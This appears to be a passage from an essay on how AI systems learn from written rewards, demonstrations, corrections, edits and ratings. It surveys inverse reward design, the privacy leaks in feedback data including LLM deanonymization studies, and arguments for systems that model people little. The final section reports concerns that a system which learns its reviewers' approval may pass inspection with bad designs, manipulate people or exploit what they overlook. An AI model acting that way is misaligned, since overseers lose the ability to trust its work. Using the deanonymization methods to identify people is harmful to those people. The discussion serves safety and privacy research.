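$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w^*\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

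The weights $\tilde w$ are those she wrote, $w^*$ are her true weights, and $\tilde M$ is the environment she had in mind. The expectation is the true reward that a robot would earn there by following her written weights. The learner can use Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$. In the courier's case, −1 per minute leads to the left road, which is best under both purposes, so the written reward is little evidence that the purpose is speed rather than the promise. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the rewards a designer might want needn't be among those she can write down.

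The exact calculation requires a sum over every reward the designer could have written, with a planning problem to solve for each. In one simpler approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in the original environment, pretends that an expert has demonstrated this behaviour β times, and learns from these imaginary demonstrations. A higher β represents more trust in the designer.

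The experiments took place in *Lavaland*, a grid with dirt, grass and a target. A program played the designer and wrote a reward for reaching the target and preferring dirt to grass. The test maps also contained lava, on about 5% of the squares, which the written reward didn't cover. The robot sampled reward functions that would explain the written one and planned its path for the worst of them, so it avoided terrain the designer had never had reason to evaluate. It ended up in lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. It also did better when the readings of two sensors, which had always matched during design, began to differ. The hardest version used a reward written in terms of a classifier's output, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

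The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer questions will be essential. They haven't tested their model of designers on people.

### Demonstrations chosen in order to teach

A courier training a new colleague might drive differently from one who is just making a delivery. Even if only speed matters, the trainer could take the right-hand road once, though it is five minutes slower, to show that it is allowed.

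Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this kind of demonstration. The teacher imagines someone who watches an ordinary performance *j* and infers the reward *R* from it. He then favours performances that would lead this observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j\mid R)=\frac{P_{\text{observing}}(R\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{observing}}(R\mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

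A higher α means a more deliberate teacher. This α is unrelated to the one in α-informative feedback. Ho and colleagues compare deliberate teaching to teaching the idea of even numbers. The examples 2, 2 and 2 are all even, but 2, 18 and 202 teach the idea much better.

Two experiments tested the model on people, with 60 participants in each. Half of the participants only did a task. The others knew that a partner would watch their moves and that their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. In the first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three goals. For each of two goals, those with a partner watching chose a path that made their destination clear early in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those who only did the task.

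In the second experiment, coloured tiles either were safe or lost the participant points. Participants who were showing how to do the task walked over more kinds of safe tile and often looped back across them. They revisited a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for participants who were only doing the task. The loops didn't significantly reduce their winnings. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard algorithm that assumes the person is only doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing.

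A learner that knows it is being taught can infer more from an example by considering why the teacher chose it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in a separate paper that when teacher and learner both understand that teaching is taking place, every pause, repetition and exaggeration can carry meaning. When Lena edits an email in order to send it, she is closer to doing a task than to teaching it. She has no reason to make her purpose clear to the software, and may not know that it is learning.

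### How much each adds to an ordinary demonstration

The courier example is small enough to compare these kinds of evidence. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.50 that the right road is off limits, and assumes that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2. The showing model uses α = 1.

| What the learner observes | Probability that the right road is off limits |
|---|---|
| One ordinary trip on the left road | 0.58 |
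| A correction from the right road to the left | 0.58 |
| Ten ordinary trips, all on the left road | 0.96 |
| A written reward of −1 per minute, treated as one demonstration | 0.58 |
| The same written reward, treated as ten demonstrations | 0.96 |
| One trip on the left road, chosen in order to teach | 0.77 |
| A correction from the right road to no delivery, with the left road closed | 0.99 |
| An exact score of −100 for the right road | 1.00 |

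Under the approximation, a written reward gives the learner the same kind of information as some number of ordinary demonstrations in the designer's environment, possibly many. With ten demonstrations, the learner becomes nearly certain of a promise that the written reward never mentions, because ten trips without a detour would be unusual for someone who merely preferred the shorter road. The learner is wrong if the designer cares only about speed and never makes detours.

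A single trip is more informative when the courier is teaching, because a teacher who cared only about speed would have driven the right road 70% of the time to show that it was allowed. If the courier was only making a delivery, the learner should have stopped at 0.58. The correction on the day of the closure is more informative than any of the demonstrations because the two purposes called for different actions that day.

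A teacher could also explain the purpose in words. *Show or Tell?* found that in a cooperative teaching game, language was more likely than demonstrations to convey nuanced information, but demonstrations were more robust when the teacher and learner perceived the situation differently, as people and machines often do.

### What an edit carries about the person

An edit is better evidence than a mark of "wrong" that a competent person is reviewing the output, because the editor found a particular fault and knew how to fix it. A mark of "wrong" could come from a program or from someone who clicked without reading. Over time, edits also show what the editor checks. If she always fixes stiff greetings but corrects only half of the wrong dates, a learner that later finds out the true dates can estimate how likely she is to notice the next wrong date.

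The words an author adds in a correction show her style, her knowledge and her errors. Some of that knowledge concerns only the case, like many of the facts that clinicians added to their notes in the study by Jeong and colleagues. But her knowledge may also reveal where she works, whom she talks to and what she has read.

Language models can identify people from their ordinary writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed direct identifiers such as names and web addresses, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and nine out of ten names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

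Lermen and colleagues also tried partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. The model named 11 of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct, although they couldn't fully verify them.

For larger numbers of people, Lermen and colleagues built a system that extracts clues from the text, searches for similar profiles and then reasons about the best candidates. When they allowed it only one wrong name in a hundred, it matched 45.1% of the Hacker News users to their profiles, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older method. At the same precision, it found only 2.8% of the matches between accounts across film discussions on Reddit. They acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easy to identify, because people who link their real profile to an account aren't trying to hide.

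Other studies infer traits instead of names. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple models can pick up sensitive traits from Reddit comments. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimated authors' ages from a small sample of the numbers that a language model holds in memory after processing their text, without using the text itself. The average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age. The 300 authors were invented people whose comments language models wrote for the SynthPAI dataset, so the result may not hold for real writers.

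*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. It describes a case that runs against stereotype, in which six leading language models misjudged an author's age and were poorly calibrated about it. It also notes that the most closely related studies use scraped or synthetic text, with labels that the writers reported themselves or a model inferred. Even so, a system can treat Lena according to false conclusions about her.

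None of these studies used edits. An edited email probably contains less of the author's style than her own writing would, since participants in Baumler and colleagues' study left much of the model's style in place. But the log stores the draft next to the edited text, so the learner can identify exactly which words are hers. An edit that deletes a pleasantry reveals little, while one that adds the late survey data and Ms Okafor's first name includes details that someone could look up with a search engine.

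### What a stream of scores can leak

A single score reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it, but the information accumulates over many scores. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, and ten scores on a ten-point scale can hold that many. Real scores carry far less information about their author, because they mostly reflect the quality of the output and people often agree. Even so, thousands of scores could be enough to identify someone.

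Researchers have long known that ratings can reveal people's identities and traits. Lermen and colleagues recall an earlier attack that used a handful of films to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014) considers how an analyst might infer gender, age and political affiliation from ratings. In *AttriGuard* (2018), a paper on defences, an attacker tries to infer where 16,238 people have lived from their ratings of phone apps, about 23 per person.

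In these cases, people chose what to rate. The app data records a zero for every app a person did not rate, so the choice of apps may reveal more than the scores. When an assistant picks the drafts and Lena scores each one, there is no such choice to learn from.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, come closer to that situation. They used ratings by real people on political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, and measured how much a description of a rater reduces a model's error in predicting her other ratings:

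$$I=H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item})-H(\text{rating}\mid\text{item, description})$$

*H* is the average prediction loss on raters the model has never seen. In all four large datasets, a sample of a person's past ratings improved the predictions significantly. Demographic details added little, except in the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. A language model could turn the ratings into a short written profile of the person's values that kept over 70% of the useful information. On the opinion survey, sorting people into two groups by such profiles kept about half of that information. Ratings can therefore reveal what somebody believes, at least when the items are controversial, though ratings of business emails would presumably reveal less.

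Data that accompanies annotators' scores can reveal as much about the annotators as the scores do. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that annotators' answers to survey questions predicted their race and gender substantially better than chance. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) models how individual annotators explain their labels. It warns that repeated behaviour may reflect sensitive traits and that nobody should use such models to infer those traits.

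No study appears to compare scores and edits directly, by having the same people score and edit the same outputs and then measuring what each record reveals. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) comes closest. It cites work that inferred users' gender from film ratings, and a claim by other researchers that written reviews would strengthen such inferences, though the survey doubts that this works well in practice. A direct comparison could borrow its measure from *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), which asks a fixed set of questions about a person and counts the share of private facts that her public record supports. For now, the claim that edits expose more of the person rests on the fact that edits can carry more information, and on studies of other kinds of text.

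The defences differ as well. In the 2014 paper, users distort their ratings before revealing them. Lena can't distort her edits in the same way, because she has to send the email. *Minimizing Mindless Mentions* (2022) proposes that software should cut product reviews down to what the task needs, removing details such as a reviewer's arthritic hands. A writing assistant could do the same to its log before training, but it would have to tell personal changes from generally useful ones, and the program that sorted the clinicians' edits did this poorly.

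### The case for systems that learn little about people

There are reasons besides privacy to limit what a system learns about its teachers. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that researchers should put more effort into powerful systems that don't model people at all.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that inspection becomes less reliable when a system has learned what its reviewers approve of. Suppose a highly capable system designs a city's transit network, and experts review the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As an illustration, suppose half of all designs are good and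 reviewers pass 90% of the good ones. If they also pass 10% of the bad ones, 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system's knowledge of the reviewers raises the pass rate for bad designs to 60%, only 60% of the approved designs are good.

They also worry about bugs. A system that pursues the wrong goal by mistake could do more damage if it understands people, because it can manipulate them or predict what they will overlook. In the worst case, a sign error would make it work against human preferences it had learned accurately. They add two speculative concerns. A detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, and it might behave like an agent with its own goals.

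An edit reveals more about its author than a score does, but this doesn't settle the choice in favour of scores, because an approval score is exactly the quantity that Kumar and Garrabrant fear a system will learn to satisfy. An assistant trained on Lena's scores is rewarded as much for an email that fools her as for one that is right. Her edit shows both that she noticed an error and what it was. That advantage disappears if the learner treats an empty edit as approval or tries to minimise the edit cost, since it can then gain from errors she misses.

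Kumar and Garrabrant discuss difficulties with their own proposal. A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use well, because someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact specification, and people tend to leave things out. Even an abstract task reveals a little about the people who made it. A transit network is for human passengers, and a set of puzzles reflects its designers' interests. Imitating human thinking may also work better for some tasks.

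Another objection is that how much a system learns about people depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A program that sells insurance will learn about its customers whoever corrects it, while one that predicts protein shapes needs to know little about people. Human feedback on how a system reaches its answers also reveals more about people than feedback on results, but without it, people would lose a chance to catch bad reasoning early. Whether to give it up depends on how far one trusts people to recognise manipulation.

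Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing methods might work without human models if "a purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the person giving feedback. Corrections suit this approach because the regret bound for coactive learning requires only a teacher, human or not, that returns a better output often enough. A route-planning program could correct the courier's route whenever it found a quicker one, as programs did in the experiments by Goetschalckx and colleagues. The learner would still receive improved actions, but they would not expose anyone's handwriting, gossip or fatigue.

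However, a solver can only improve an output by the standard someone gave it. If an engineer told it to minimise driving time, it will send the courier down the right-hand road when the left-hand one closes, and its corrections will never reveal the promise to the residents. Replacing the dispatcher with a solver means the corrections expose much less about her, but it also removes the one person who would have stopped the van from taking that road.
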